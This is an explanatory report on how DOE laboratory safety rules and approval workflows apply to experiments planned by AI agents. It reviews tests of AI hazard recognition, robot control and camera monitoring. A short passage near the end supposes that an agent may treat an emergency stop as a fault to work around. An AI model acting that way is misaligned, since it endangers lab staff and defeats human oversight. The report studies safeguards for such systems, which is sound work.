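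Part of the problem was that the models gave little visual attention to transparent glassware, a serious weakness in a chemistry laboratory. Sharper images and close-up views from the wrist cameras helped. When Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from the prompt, the two models they tested became considerably less safe. Laboratories can easily avoid this by including such rules.

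The scores warrant some caution because GPT-5.2, which scored highest, also helped write the tasks. GPT-4o graded the answers, and did so generously. It rated GPT-5.2's plans at 86.6, almost the same as the human plans at 88.4, although only 50 percent of the model's plans matched the experts' closely enough to pass, compared with 85 percent of the human ones. Some of the plans that failed to match may have been safe alternatives, so the true difference is probably between the two measures. Newer models have also come out since the March 2026 test. Even so, a model that underestimates the danger in a third of high-risk scenes is not ready to be the only safeguard.

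### Cameras that watch the room

AI can also monitor a laboratory while other software runs it. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the University of Liverpool, where three mobile robots share a laboratory with chemists. The system uses cameras to check for people without lab coats, people on the floor and hot spots above 55 °C. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, interprets the pictures of people. If the system detects an emergency, the model also uses a map to choose where the robots should go to keep out of the way.

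The team replayed recordings of staff in the laboratory, some of them pretending to have collapsed, and placed simulated emergencies on the map, without starting real fires or putting anyone at risk. The 2025 preprint of *Chemist Eye* reported 97 percent accuracy at spotting hazards. The published version reports 88 percent, after a harder test with 900 more images that showed up to three people, some partly hidden. Accuracy measured on clear pictures of one person may therefore be too high for more crowded scenes.

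False alarms may be the bigger problem. In the harder test, the more accurate of the two locally run models recognized 97 percent of the people on the floor but also raised the alarm for 17 percent of the people who were fine. If it checked one person every minute for eight hours, it would raise about 80 false alarms a day. People soon ignore such a system or switch it off. Wattoo and colleagues visited another self-driving laboratory at the University of British Columbia that had already stopped using safety sensors, partly because of frequent false alarms.

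In the fire tests, the models chose where to send the robots. Ordinary code could first remove every location too close to a person or a hazard, leaving the model to choose from a list of safe ones.

| Choosing where to send the robots | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Fire, two local models, no list or the full list of locations | 28 of 80 |
| Fire, same models, only safe locations listed | 36 of 40 |
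| Collapsed person, same models, only safe locations listed | 27 of 40 |
| Both emergencies, GPT-4o mini, only safe locations listed | 38 of 40 |

Most of the safety came from the filter, which needs no AI. Without it, the models often sent robots close to the fire, which the team notes a person looking at the map would avoid at once. The headline figure of 95 percent for robot decisions is fair for GPT-4o mini, but for the two local models it reflects the better results. Their combined success rate with the filter was 63 of 80, or 79 percent.

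The system also has a simple rule that freezes the robots if someone is not wearing a lab coat. The robots froze every time the model spotted a missing coat. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues acknowledge that a solvent fire can spread within seconds, probably too fast for the robots to get clear. They concluded in the preprint that such models were not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions on their own, but showed promise for alerting people.

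### Knowing the answer and doing the job

A model can know that a centrifuge needs balanced tubes and still load it wrongly. *Labference* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 12-slot rotor, in which two tubes of equal weight must sit opposite each other. If a robot plans to use slots 1 and 7 but the first tube ends up in slot 2, the second must go in slot 8. Putting it in slot 7 as planned would unbalance the rotor. The robot can avoid this mistake by checking where the first tube went, without knowing anything more about centrifuges.

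The team has so far published results for a simpler task in a simulator. A sample sits on a balance, and the robot must add one of four weights (10, 20, 50 or 100 grams) to reach a target. If the balance shows 150 grams and the target is 160, the robot should add the 10-gram weight. Liu and colleagues score the choice of weight separately from completion of the task.

| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
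|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, a robot-control model | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.5, a robot-control model | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| A GPT model directing the robot | 10 | 100% | 80% |

The two robot-control models turn camera images and instructions directly into arm movements. After training on 180 demonstrations, they could pick up a weight and place it on the balance, but they chose the correct weight no more often than chance, about 25 percent of the time. In one trial the robot needed to add 10 grams, and π0.5 smoothly delivered the 100-gram weight, which would have been a tenfold overdose with a reactive chemical.

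The GPT system had the opposite problem. It always chose correctly but failed to finish two of the ten trials, and the team links the failures to weights that slipped or fell from the gripper. A written exam would not have revealed these failures. If each step of a ten-step procedure succeeded 80 percent of the time and the robot could not recover from a failure, it would finish only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Ten trials are too few to estimate the true success rate precisely, and the systems did not all face the same conditions, so the table is better evidence of two kinds of failure than of which system is best.

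Slow computation is also a hazard. The GPT system needed about 30 minutes of computing for each trial and only 50 seconds of movement. This did no harm in the simulator, which pauses the simulated world while the model computes its next move. In a real laboratory, a self-heating reaction could boil over during that half hour.

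## How does a DOE laboratory authorize an experiment?

The contractor that operates a DOE laboratory authorizes most experiments itself, under a safety program that DOE has approved. A scientist describes the work, identifies its hazards and sets the controls. Managers then approve the work, and everyone who will carry it out needs separate permission. At every step, the rules assume that identified people define and perform the work.

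### From federal regulation to laboratory manual

The legal basis is 10 CFR Part 851, a federal regulation titled *Worker Safety and Health Program* (eCFR, 2006). Contractors must keep their workplaces free of recognized hazards that could kill or seriously harm workers. Each contractor explains how it will do this in a written program and sends it to the head of the local DOE office. If that official doesn't respond within 90 days, the program counts as approved. No work may take place without an approved program, and every year the contractor must either update it or confirm that it needs no changes.

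The regulation also sets some minimum steps. Contractors must analyze the hazards of individual jobs, train workers no later than their first assignment to a hazardous job, and follow many of the standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies to private employers. Workers may refuse a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious harm and that there is no time to go through the usual channels. The regulation defines a worker as an employee of a DOE contractor. (Separate rules cover most radiation hazards.)

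The contract adds a second set of safety requirements. A standard clause, *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2000), requires the contractor to run a documented safety system that DOE has approved. The contractor remains responsible for meeting the safety requirements "regardless of the performer of the work," including when it hires a subcontractor.

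DOE orders are the third layer. The main one here is Order 450.2, DOE's *Integrated Safety Management* (2011). An order usually has an attachment listing requirements for contractors, which bind a contractor once they are in its contract. They stay there until someone changes the contract, even if DOE has cancelled the order. Two laboratories can therefore work under different versions of the same order.

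Finally, each laboratory turns these requirements into its own procedures. Berkeley Lab's are in its *Environment, Safety & Health (ES&H) Manual*, which describes how staff must control hazards.

### Five functions and seven principles

Integrated Safety Management is DOE's required cycle for all work. It has five functions:

1. Define the work.
2. Analyze its hazards.
3. Set controls for those hazards.
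4. Do the work within the controls.
5. Learn from the result and improve the controls.

The contract clause also sets out seven principles for running the cycle:

1. The managers in charge of the work are responsible for its safety.
2. Everyone knows who is responsible for what.
3. People have the experience, knowledge and skills that their duties demand.
4. Managers give safety enough money and staff, and treat protecting people as a priority.
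5. People evaluate the hazards and agree on safety requirements before the work starts.
6. The controls suit the particular job and its hazards.
7. DOE and the contractor agree on the conditions for starting and running operations.

The first principle makes researchers' own managers, rather than a separate safety office, mainly responsible for safety. Safety specialists advise the managers and must agree to the most hazardous work. The third principle, competence, is the most explicit about people. In Berkeley Lab's *ISM Quick Reference*, it includes training, experience and "fitness for duty," a term that usually covers things like illness and exhaustion.

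### Describing an experiment at Berkeley

Suppose a chemist at Berkeley Lab wants to make zinc oxide by mixing a zinc acetate solution with sodium hydroxide, filtering out the solid and drying it in an oven. The lab's manual chapter on Work Planning and Control explains how to get permission (Berkeley Lab, 2025). The process also covers short and unusual jobs, so the chemist must follow it even though the work takes only an afternoon.

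The chemist's division appoints a Project Lead, who is responsible for the safety of a group of activities. The Project Lead chooses an Activity Lead for each activity or fills that role too. In this case the chemist is the Activity Lead and writes the description of work in Activity Manager, the laboratory's planning software.

A broad description is enough for low-risk work. For anything riskier, the Activity Lead should describe the materials and how people will handle them, the steps that pose a significant hazard, any special waste procedures, and any hazardous equipment. The manual's examples of such equipment include furnaces, centrifuges and robots. The Activity Lead can also set limits. For example, the chemist might allow batches of up to half a liter and oven temperatures of up to 120 °C. Together with the list of materials, these limits would form the experiment's operating envelope.

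Supervisors can waive authorization for people who attend meetings or consult but do no hands-on work. Such a colleague could suggest the whole zinc oxide recipe without appearing in the system, because the Activity Lead is responsible for turning the suggestion into a description of work.

### Grading the hazards

The Activity Lead picks the hazards from a list in the software. The laboratory's Environment/Health/Safety Division has already graded each hazard from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and the highest grade becomes the grade for the whole activity. Sodium hydroxide is a common corrosive, so the zinc oxide experiment would probably be Level 2.

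| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical hazards | Ordinary chemicals in a fume hood, stepladders | Common corrosives and solvents, forklifts | Toxic gas, high stored energy, live electrical parts |
| Activity Lead and Project Lead | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Division safety coordinator | Gets a notice | Gets a notice, or approves if the division requires it | Approves |
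| Safety specialists | No required review | No required review | Must agree |
| Division director or substitute | No role | No role | Approves |
| Worker's own supervisor | Gets a notice | Gets a notice | Must approve the worker's participation |
| Renewal | Every three years | Every two years | Every year |

This method is quick and consistent, but it can miss dangerous combinations. Ten Level 2 hazards still make a Level 2 activity. Two substances that are manageable alone but react violently together would also stay at Level 2, unless the Activity Lead recognizes the reaction and adds it as a separate hazard. The software does show the Activity Lead any Level 3 hazards from other people's work in the same room, which would help a chemist about to heat a solvent next to someone else's gas cylinder.

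The software then proposes controls for each hazard. The Activity Lead can't remove controls required by law or laboratory policy, but can switch off those that are only recommended. Any recommended controls left on become requirements for that activity.

### Approving the work and the worker

At Level 2, the zinc oxide experiment needs approval from the Activity Lead and the Project Lead. The Activity Lead's approval is automatic when the form is submitted. Since one person may hold both roles, a single researcher can apparently describe, grade and approve a low- or moderate-hazard experiment, and the safety coordinator is only notified. Some divisions prevent this at Level 2 by requiring the coordinator's approval.

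For a Level 3 activity, safety specialists review the work before the managers approve it. They ask for more information, can edit the entry directly and may inspect the room. If the Activity Lead changes the plan after the specialists have finished, the entry becomes a draft again. No DOE official takes part in this sequence at any level.

Approval of the experiment doesn't give anyone permission to do it. The Activity Lead must also add each worker by name, and the software starts everyone at "not authorized to work." Before letting someone work unsupervised, the Activity Lead makes three checks:

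- The software shows whether the person has completed the required courses. The Activity Lead can waive a course if the person won't do the task it covers.
- The person must have had on-the-job training, which should include the hazards and controls of this particular activity.
- The Activity Lead must judge, from talking to the person and watching them work, that they can do the job safely.

Someone still in training can work under supervision. A fully trained person may work unsupervised but not necessarily alone. Berkeley Lab bans working alone if, even with the controls in place, an accident could leave the person unable to escape or call for help. The worker must also read the hazards and controls and accept them in the software before starting.

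A division can use a different system if the head of the safety division agrees that it is equivalent. The application must still show how the laboratory could confirm that "a specific individual" is authorized to do a piece of work, and both the worker and the supervisor must sign.

### When the plan changes

An authorization covers a range of work, so the chemist doesn't need permission for every batch. For example, the chemist can dry the powder at 110 °C instead of 90 °C because the limit is 120 °C. A new review is necessary when the authorization expires, or earlier if the work, the hazards or the controls change significantly.

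Suppose the chemist wants to turn some of the zinc oxide into zinc sulfide by heating it in hydrogen sulfide, a toxic and flammable gas. The Activity Lead adds the gas to the entry, which raises the activity from Level 2 to Level 3. The specialists, the safety coordinator and the division director must then review it, and each worker's supervisor must agree to that person taking part. In the meantime, the old version remains valid, so the chemist can keep making zinc oxide but can't use the gas. Once the new version is active, every worker has to accept the new conditions.

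Other changes are harder to classify. If the original description mentions only "drying in an oven," nobody can tell whether 300 °C is within the approved work. A vague description rarely needs editing, but it leaves whoever is at the bench to decide whether a change is covered. The process works best when that person knows enough chemistry to recognize which changes matter.

The fifth function, learning from results, partly relies on people visiting the laboratory. Under Berkeley Lab's *Computing Sciences Integrated Safety Management Plan* (2022), for example, supervisors inspect their staff's workspaces every year and help investigate accidents.

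### Choosing the controls

Contractors can't simply pick whichever control is cheapest. Part 851 sets an order of preference, often called the hierarchy of controls. For the hydrogen sulfide experiment, it might work like this:

| Order | Type of control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the hazard or substitute something safer | Buy zinc sulfide instead of making it |
| 2 | Engineered controls | A ventilated gas cabinet, and a detector that closes the supply valve |
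| 3 | Work practices and administrative controls | A written procedure and a ban on working alone |
| 4 | Personal protective equipment | Breathing apparatus |

Contractors must use the first two types of control "where feasible and appropriate." If the experiment is meant to study how the gas reacts with zinc oxide, buying the product would defeat its purpose. The chemist would then move down the list and probably need to combine several types of control.

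The order makes sense because the controls near the top depend less on people doing the right thing at the right moment. For example, a rule telling staff to leave if they smell hydrogen sulfide can fail because the gas can deaden the sense of smell at dangerous concentrations. A detector that closes the valve doesn't rely on anyone smelling the gas, although someone still has to maintain it.

Using less of a substance can also limit the worst case. Hydrogen sulfide is immediately dangerous at about 100 parts per million. In a room of 60 cubic meters, or 60,000 liters, that concentration requires

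60,000 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 6 liters of gas.

If the cylinder can release only 3 liters of gas at room pressure, a complete leak would raise the concentration in the room to at most 50 parts per million once the gas mixed evenly. The air beside the leak could still be deadly, so the ventilated cabinet would remain necessary.

Berkeley Lab's software doesn't exactly follow the federal order. By default, it lists engineered controls first and protective equipment second, ahead of work practices and administrative controls. The Activity Lead can rearrange the list, and Part 851 applies regardless of the order shown. More importantly, the software proposes controls only for hazards the Activity Lead has already selected, so a person has to consider the best option, avoiding the hazard altogether, earlier in the process.

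### Argonne's version

Argonne follows the same cycle with different paperwork. It has a laboratory-wide procedure, and its divisions write their own instructions for carrying it out, such as the Physics Division's *Work Planning and Control Procedure*. Berkeley Lab instead puts most of the detail in one manual and lets divisions adjust a few parts of it.

Argonne has also used generic approvals for common tasks. Training slides from 2018 from the Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's large X-ray facility, describe one that covers cleaning samples with common solvents, grinding metal powders and heating samples on a hot plate. Work outside the generic approvals needs its own work control document, and the planning system helps define the controls from a list of hazards. Drying zinc oxide might well fit the generic approval, but heating it in hydrogen sulfide almost certainly would not.

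Anyone at either laboratory can stop dangerous work. Argonne's manual makes this a responsibility as well as a right, according to a procedure from the Advanced Photon Source. A person standing beside the experiment is therefore one of the safeguards, even if they had no part in planning it.

### Visiting teams at an X-ray beamline

Scientists from other institutions who bring their own samples to facilities such as the Advanced Photon Source and Berkeley's Advanced Light Source follow a separate approval process, based on an Experiment Safety Assessment Form. Both facilities produce intense X-rays and send them to experimental stations called beamlines.

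If the chemist wanted to use X-rays at Argonne's Advanced Photon Source (APS) to watch zinc oxide turn into zinc sulfide, the chemist's team would fill out an experiment safety form. The form starts with information from the team's request for beam time, according to the facility's *Experiment Safety Overview*. The team then names a spokesperson who will be on site and describes the procedure, samples and hazards. Safety staff and beamline representatives review the form. The facility's system also uses it to generate a hazard control plan, which lists the controls the team must use, according to *APS Experiment Safety Reviews*.

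The Advanced Photon Source's *ESAF Instructions* require the team to submit the form at least three weeks before the experiment, and a form that arrives less than 15 days ahead is subject to automatic rejection. The team must list everything it might bring, including samples it may not use. Visiting scientists can then choose among the approved samples as results come in, but they can't add new ones during the experiment.

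Berkeley's Advanced Light Source has a similar rule. The team can add people to an approved form at any time, but new materials or equipment require a new version and another review, according to *Using the ESAF Application*. Subject-matter experts, a safety manager and beamline staff take part in the review.

The Advanced Light Source's *Safety at the ALS* states that remote experiments also need a form, but its *ESAF Certification* requires signatures only from people on site. Before starting work, they must confirm that they have read the form and accept its conditions. This requirement makes sense for protecting people near the equipment, but someone who chooses the next measurement remotely may not have to sign, even though that choice can affect those people.

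### The accelerator safety order

These facilities produce X-rays by accelerating electrons almost to the speed of light, so they must also follow Order 420.2E, DOE's *Safety of Accelerators* (2026), which covers radiation and other hazards specific to accelerators. The usual safety programs still cover ordinary hazards, such as the toxicity of hydrogen sulfide. But the contractor must check whether these hazards could cause or worsen an accelerator accident, for example if a gas fire damaged a radiation interlock.

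Before an accelerator can operate, the contractor needs four things:

- a safety assessment that analyzes the hazards and explains the controls
- a safety envelope, approved by DOE, that sets the limits and essential controls for operation
- a process for reviewing anything that the assessment and the envelope may not cover
- a readiness review to check that the equipment, staff and procedures are in place

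The local DOE manager usually approves the envelope. If an accident could expose people at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation (roughly three years of natural background radiation), or to chemicals above a set emergency level, a more senior official decides.

The review process is more precise than Berkeley Lab's test of a "significant" change. The contractor asks whether a proposed activity would introduce an accelerator hazard that the envelope doesn't adequately address, or would exceed the envelope's limits. If it would do either, DOE must approve it before it begins. If someone discovers such a hazard during operation, staff must immediately suspend the affected work and make the equipment safe.

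The order covers work with samples as well as the electron beam. DOE counts receiving, preparing and installing samples, and handling them afterward, as part of accelerator operations, so the contractor's assessment has to include a robot that loads samples into an X-ray beam.

Most ordinary laboratory instruments are exempt from these four requirements. The exemption covers machines with beam energies up to 10 million electronvolts, and simple machines whose effects stay within the local work area. DOE's examples include commercial electron microscopes and X-ray generators, so an X-ray instrument like A-Lab's would normally fall under the general safety rules instead.

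### Which versions apply after August 2026

DOE revised or cancelled about 58 directives in August 2026, 34 of which were in Berkeley Lab's contract, according to the lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). The accelerator order was one of them, but the basic system for authorizing experiments appears to be intact. The clearest public evidence is the list of orders that Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, publishes from its contract.

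| Document | Latest version | Position after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Worker safety rule, Part 851 | Text of July 2026 | Still applies, with changes proposed for reactor testing |
| Order 450.2, Integrated Safety Management | Change 1, January 2017 | Still in Fermilab's contract |
| Order 420.2E, accelerator safety | August 5, 2026 | In Fermilab's contract since August 18, 2026 |
| Berkeley Lab's Work Planning and Control chapter | October 3, 2025 | Older than the revision, which may lead to updates |

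DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy proposed changes to Part 851 in January 2026 to speed up reactor testing, so the changes would probably have little effect on ordinary chemistry. They would remove several requirements, according to AIHA's *DOE Proposes Changes to Worker Health, Safety Regulations* (2026), a notice from an association of workplace health specialists. The eCFR text of July 13, 2026 does not include the changes.

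Berkeley Lab said in August that it would update its policies, procedures and training over the coming weeks and months to match the revised orders. Its published accelerator policy, *Accelerator Safety* (2024), was written for the previous order, 420.2D. The lab must still follow 420.2D unless its contract has changed.

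## Where does that system fit experiments planned by AI, and where does it not?

DOE's safety system suits AI-planned experiments well when people have set the allowed materials, quantities and conditions, and the software only chooses among them. It suits them less well when an agent picks its own materials or writes its own procedures, because the system relies on a competent person to notice when a plan goes beyond what managers approved. The contractor is responsible for safety in both cases.

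The table covers the five functions of Integrated Safety Management in order. An answer marked "Inference" follows from rules written for people and equipment, but no rule states it for AI.

| Function | Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the work | Is a goal enough? | At most for low-hazard work | Berkeley Lab's manual |
| Analyze hazards | Can people analyze experiments that nobody has chosen yet? | Yes, within fixed limits | Inference |
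| Set controls | Is an instruction to the agent a control? | A weak one | Inference |
| Do the work | Is the agent a worker? | No | Federal regulation |
| Do the work | How does an agent prove its competence? | No clear answer | Open |
| Do the work | Who can stop the work at 3 a.m.? | Any worker who discovers a serious danger, if there is one | Federal regulation, with a gap |
| Learn and improve | Does a model update need review? | Yes, if it significantly changes the work, hazards or controls | Inference |

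### A goal is not a scope

A goal such as "find a better battery material" leaves open which chemicals the robot will heat, so at Berkeley Lab it could serve by itself as a description only of low-hazard work. The lab's manual doesn't mention AI, but it requires authorization for "unpredictable" work, so a chemist doesn't have to know every experiment in advance. For riskier work, a goal combined with a list of materials and a maximum quantity and temperature would probably be enough.

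Connecting an agent directly to the instruments also removes the step in which the Activity Lead turns a suggestion into a description of work. That step remains when an agent only advises a chemist, as it did for the colleague's suggestion in the zinc oxide example. If the agent sends its plan straight to the robot, the description has to be complete before the campaign starts. This will matter for the agents that Berkeley Lab plans for A-Lab.

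### Analyzing experiments nobody has chosen

Part 851 requires contractors to look for "existing and potential" hazards and to analyze them for each job or activity. It doesn't require a separate analysis of each experiment, so a contractor can work out the worst that could happen within a set of limits and approve every experiment inside them.

Laboratories already do something similar. Some Berkeley Lab authorizations set a "safety operating envelope" for all or part of a building, partly to deal with hazards that arise when operations interact. Argonne's X-ray facility approves a list of samples, and visiting scientists choose among them as results come in.

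People have to set these limits in advance. Canty and colleagues note that an optimizer can learn some of its constraints during experiments. That is fine for finding out that a mixture is too thick to pump, but to find the temperature at which a mixture explodes, the software would have to cause an explosion.

### Controls without anyone at the bench

Many controls work only if a person is present. A warning label on a bottle has no effect on an AI agent unless someone gives the agent the same information, and a strange smell goes unnoticed if the room is empty. But enclosing a robot keeps people away from the hazard, which is better than giving them gloves.

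Telling an agent to keep the furnace below 700 °C is much like giving staff a written rule. The instruction is at best an administrative control, and the federal order of preference ranks those below engineered controls, such as a furnace that cannot exceed 700 °C. Contractors must also address hazards when they buy equipment, products and services. That requirement presumably covers a subscription to an AI model that will run instruments, although the regulation predates such products.

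### Who is the worker, and who is competent?

The agent is not a worker under Part 851, because a worker is an employee of a contractor. The people who stock the powders, clean the sample holders and repair the robots are workers. The contractor must keep their workplace safe whoever or whatever planned the experiment, and it could not escape a fine by blaming its software. According to the eCFR, DOE can fine a contractor up to $121,876 per violation if it indemnifies that contractor for nuclear accidents, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

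Responsibility inside the laboratory is harder to assign. At Berkeley Lab, Activity Leads may not delegate their role, although they can name other people to authorize workers. The lead of an AI-run campaign therefore remains responsible for experiments they didn't choose and may not have seen. To supervise the campaign properly, the lead would need to understand both the chemistry and how the agent tends to fail. Berkeley Lab bases its required courses on the hazards the lead selects, so a campaign with ordinary solvents would require training in solvents but not necessarily in AI.

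There is no equivalent of a training record for the agent. An Activity Lead decides whether a person is ready by talking to them and watching them work, and could try the same with an agent. But people who talk sensibly about laboratory hazards usually recognize them at the bench too, and the LABSHIELD tests showed that this is much less true of AI models. A useful test would have to resemble the actual campaign, with the same instruments and some deliberately dangerous requests.

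### Stopping work at 3 a.m.

Workers have the right to stop work when they discover that employees are exposed to an imminent danger or another serious hazard. If a furnace overheats in an empty laboratory at night, there may be nobody to discover it. Strictly speaking, there may also be no exposed employee until a firefighter or chemist enters.

Part 851 refers to people who perform work at a DOE workplace, so it is unclear whether someone who responds to an alert from home, as A-Lab's graduate students can, counts as a worker. Berkeley Lab's own rules are broader and cover telework that has no other authorization process. Either way, the laboratory can give the person on call the authority to stop the run, but it is harder to make sure that they wake up, understand the alert and can act in time.

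Part 851 doesn't give software stop-work authority, but it allows contractors to take extra protective measures, so they can install automatic shutdowns. *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* (Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts from national laboratories and universities, meeting in Denver in 2024, called for systems that safely shut down an experiment when conditions become abnormal. They also wanted people to oversee critical safety decisions. Restarting after an emergency stop is surely one of these, because an agent working to finish its campaign may treat the stop as another fault to work around.

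### When the model changes

The fifth function is meant to draw safety lessons from the work, but an optimizer uses each experiment's results to improve yield or conductivity. If a sample boils over and the software records only a low yield, that record can guide later experiments but won't help improve safety. Someone has to decide in advance which events, such as an unexpected temperature rise, the software will report to a person as well as to the optimizer.

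Improving the agent's model can also invalidate an earlier approval. Berkeley Lab requires a new review when the work, hazards or controls change, and a model update may not change any of them. If the furnace cannot exceed 700 °C and the robot can reach only 20 approved powders, a worse model may waste samples, but it can't add a banned ingredient. But if the reviewers relied on the model to reject dangerous mixtures, the model was one of the controls, and replacing it probably calls for a new review.

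The White House memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025) gives a more precise test. A modification is significant if it meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Suppose a laboratory tested an agent on 100 procedures, and a new version writes longer procedures with more transfers between vials. The old results no longer describe the agent running the robot. The same reasoning applies to changes in the agent's tools, since giving an old model control of a gas valve could easily matter more than installing a new model.

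If the agent uses a model on a company's servers, the company may update it without any action by the laboratory, so the contract should let the laboratory keep a fixed version or at least require the company to give notice. One update may also affect many experiments at once. Labcompare's *In 5 Years, Federal Lab Wants AI to Influence Every Experiment* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has designed ARCADIA, which links AI agents, robots and data, as a platform for all its laboratories to share. A change that is harmless in one laboratory could be dangerous in another, so each Activity Lead would need to hear about it.

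Part 851 also requires contractors to analyze modifications to equipment, but it doesn't specify whether an AI model is equipment. A contractor could ask DOE's general counsel for an official interpretation. The answer would bind DOE only in its dealings with the contractor that asked.

### Three ways to approve the work

A laboratory can have a person approve each experiment, approve a whole operating envelope, or review only the exceptions that software flags.

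| Form of approval | What a person reviews | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each experiment | Every plan before it runs | Can catch an odd combination or a dangerous order of steps | Slow, and attention fades |
| Operating envelope | The materials and limits, once | No waiting inside the limits | Depends on a correct worst-case analysis |
| Exceptions only | Plans that software flags | Takes the least time | Misses any hazard that the software doesn't recognize |

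Approving each experiment individually can be practical. A-Lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would have taken about three and a half hours a day. But the robots would sometimes have waited overnight for approval, and a chemist who had already approved 300 harmless recipes might not have read the next one very carefully.

This method doesn't work for faster experiments. Sandia's light-steering system runs about one test a minute, although the tests hardly need individual safety reviews because only the pattern of light changes. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that SLAC's LCLS-II X-ray laser can now produce in 30 seconds the amount of data that used to take an hour, while operators need minutes to adjust the settings.

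Exceptions-only approval has the opposite problem. If nine of A-Lab's 355 recipes had been dangerous and the software had missed a third of them, about the rate at which GPT-5.2 underestimated high-risk scenes in LABSHIELD, three would have gone ahead without review. LABSHIELD used photographs rather than recipes, so the miss rate for recipes could be very different. Exceptions-only approval also fits poorly with the principle that people evaluate the hazards before work starts, because nobody evaluates the plans that the software passes.

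Envelope approval is the closest to what DOE laboratories already do. It also defines "exception" more safely, as a plan that falls outside the approved limits, and the system holds any such plan until a person has reviewed it. The software only has to compare the plan with a list, not judge whether it is dangerous.

### An illustrative example: 20 powders

Suppose an agent may mix any two, three or four of 20 permitted powders and heat the mixture. The number of possible combinations is

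190 pairs + 1,140 sets of three + 4,845 sets of four = 6,175.

A chemist who spent ten minutes on each set of ingredients would need about 1,029 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work, to review them all once. Reviewing each set at five different temperatures would take five times as long.

Checking only the 190 pairs would take about 32 hours. It would also rule out many larger mixtures, since banning one pair removes all 172 combinations that contain it. Adding a powder later would mean checking 20 new pairs in a little over three hours, instead of 1,350 new combinations in 225 hours.

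However, checking pairs can miss reactions that need three ingredients. Manufacturers make white phosphorus, which catches fire in air, by heating calcium phosphate with carbon and sand. Without the sand, the reaction needs a hotter furnace. A reviewer who checked only pairs might decide that all three were safe at the permitted temperature.

A limit on quantity can cover combinations that nobody has reviewed. Suppose each sample weighs at most half a gram, and no mixture of the permitted powders can release more than 4,000 joules per gram. That is about as much as thermite, the mixture of aluminum and iron oxide that railroads use to weld track. Each sample sits in a 20-gram ceramic crucible, and warming one gram of the ceramic by 1 °C takes about 1 joule. If all the heat goes into the crucible, its average temperature rises by at most

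(0.5 × 4,000) / (20 × 1) = 100 °C.

In a furnace at 700 °C, the crucible would therefore average no more than 800 °C. This holds for all 6,175 combinations in any proportions, including the three-way reactions that a check of pairs would miss. But it is a limit on heat alone, and it can fail in several ways:

- **Air.** The calculation assumes that everything that reacts is in the crucible. Aluminum powder burning in air takes oxygen from outside and releases about 31,000 joules per gram, enough to heat the crucible by 775 °C. The limit would work only if the furnace excluded air or the list excluded such metals.
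- **Hot spots.** Burning thermite exceeds 2,000 °C, so it could damage the crucible where it touches it, even if the average temperature stayed low.
- **Gas.** Magnesium carbonate absorbs heat as it breaks down, so it would pass any test based on heat released. But half a gram in a sealed 10-milliliter tube at 900 °C would produce a pressure of nearly 60 atmospheres.
- **Accumulation.** If the robot threw 355 unheated samples into the same waste container, it would hold about 180 grams of mixed powders. The limit has to apply to the furnace and the waste container as well as to each sample.
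- **Toxicity.** A small amount of a poisonous product can harm someone without releasing any heat.

The quantity limit and the check of pairs work best together. Reviewing the pairs takes less than a week and removes the obvious dangers, and the limit reduces the harm from whatever the reviewer misses. A separate check for gas and toxic products would still be necessary.

### What DOE's AI policy covers

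The Department of Energy's policy *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves out most laboratory research because it does not apply to the use of generative AI "to carry out basic research or applied research." It covers only AI that generates content such as text, code or images, which would include a language-model agent but probably not a Bayesian optimizer. Where the policy applies, it makes users responsible for any AI output they rely on and requires them to check it in proportion to the risk. It describes AI as a way to support human decisions, not replace them.

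The Department of Energy (DOE) broadened the exemption within a month. The original text of December 29, 2025 kept research under the policy if its purpose was to develop particular AI applications for the department or the nation, "such as the Genesis Mission." DOE removed that exception on January 28, 2026, classing the edit as an administrative change. The original wording could well have applied to Berkeley's planned A-Lab agents, but the current wording probably does not.

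The White House memo comes closer to addressing the physical risks. In it, the Office of Management and Budget presumes that AI is "high-impact" if it is the main basis for robot movements that could seriously injure someone, or for the use of hazardous chemicals. Agencies must test such systems before use, get an independent review of the impact assessment, train the operators and monitor the results. They must provide a fail-safe where practicable. These requirements would resolve several of the open questions about agents in laboratories.

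However, the memo also exempts research, except where the purpose is to develop AI applications for an agency's own use. This exception is close to the one DOE deleted from its policy, so the memo might apply to a Genesis agent that the policy does not cover. It is unclear whether an agent that a contractor builds for its own scientists is for the agency's use. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter* (2026), from May, still listed both documents among its references.

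Safety specialists might not pay much attention even to a system that the memo covers. DOE relies partly on the owners of AI systems to report high-impact uses, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025). DOE's AI Governance Board must meet at least once a year. The plan's list of offices on the board includes cybersecurity, privacy, budget and legal counsel, but not worker safety.

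A few DOE documents directly address AI-run laboratories, including the Denver workshop report, the recommendations in Livermore's presentation on Genesis agents, and the call for proposals that led to the four robotics testbeds. DOE asked in that call for reusable safety and evaluation tools, including for high-hazard settings where people have limited access, according to its *DOE Announces 2026 Lab Call on Robotics and Automation Testbeds* (2026). None of these documents sets safety rules for contractors in general.

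There may be others. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *DOE Standards of Interest to the DNFSB* (2026) lists well over 100 DOE rules, directives and technical standards as of February 2026, and only the generative AI policy has AI in its title. But the board oversees defense nuclear facilities, and its list covers only documents relevant to that work.

### Do AI-planned experiments need new rules?

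One position is that existing safety management already covers this work. Under the generative AI policy, these systems "must be governed by all existing DOE orders and policies." The contractor is also responsible for safety regardless of who performs the work.

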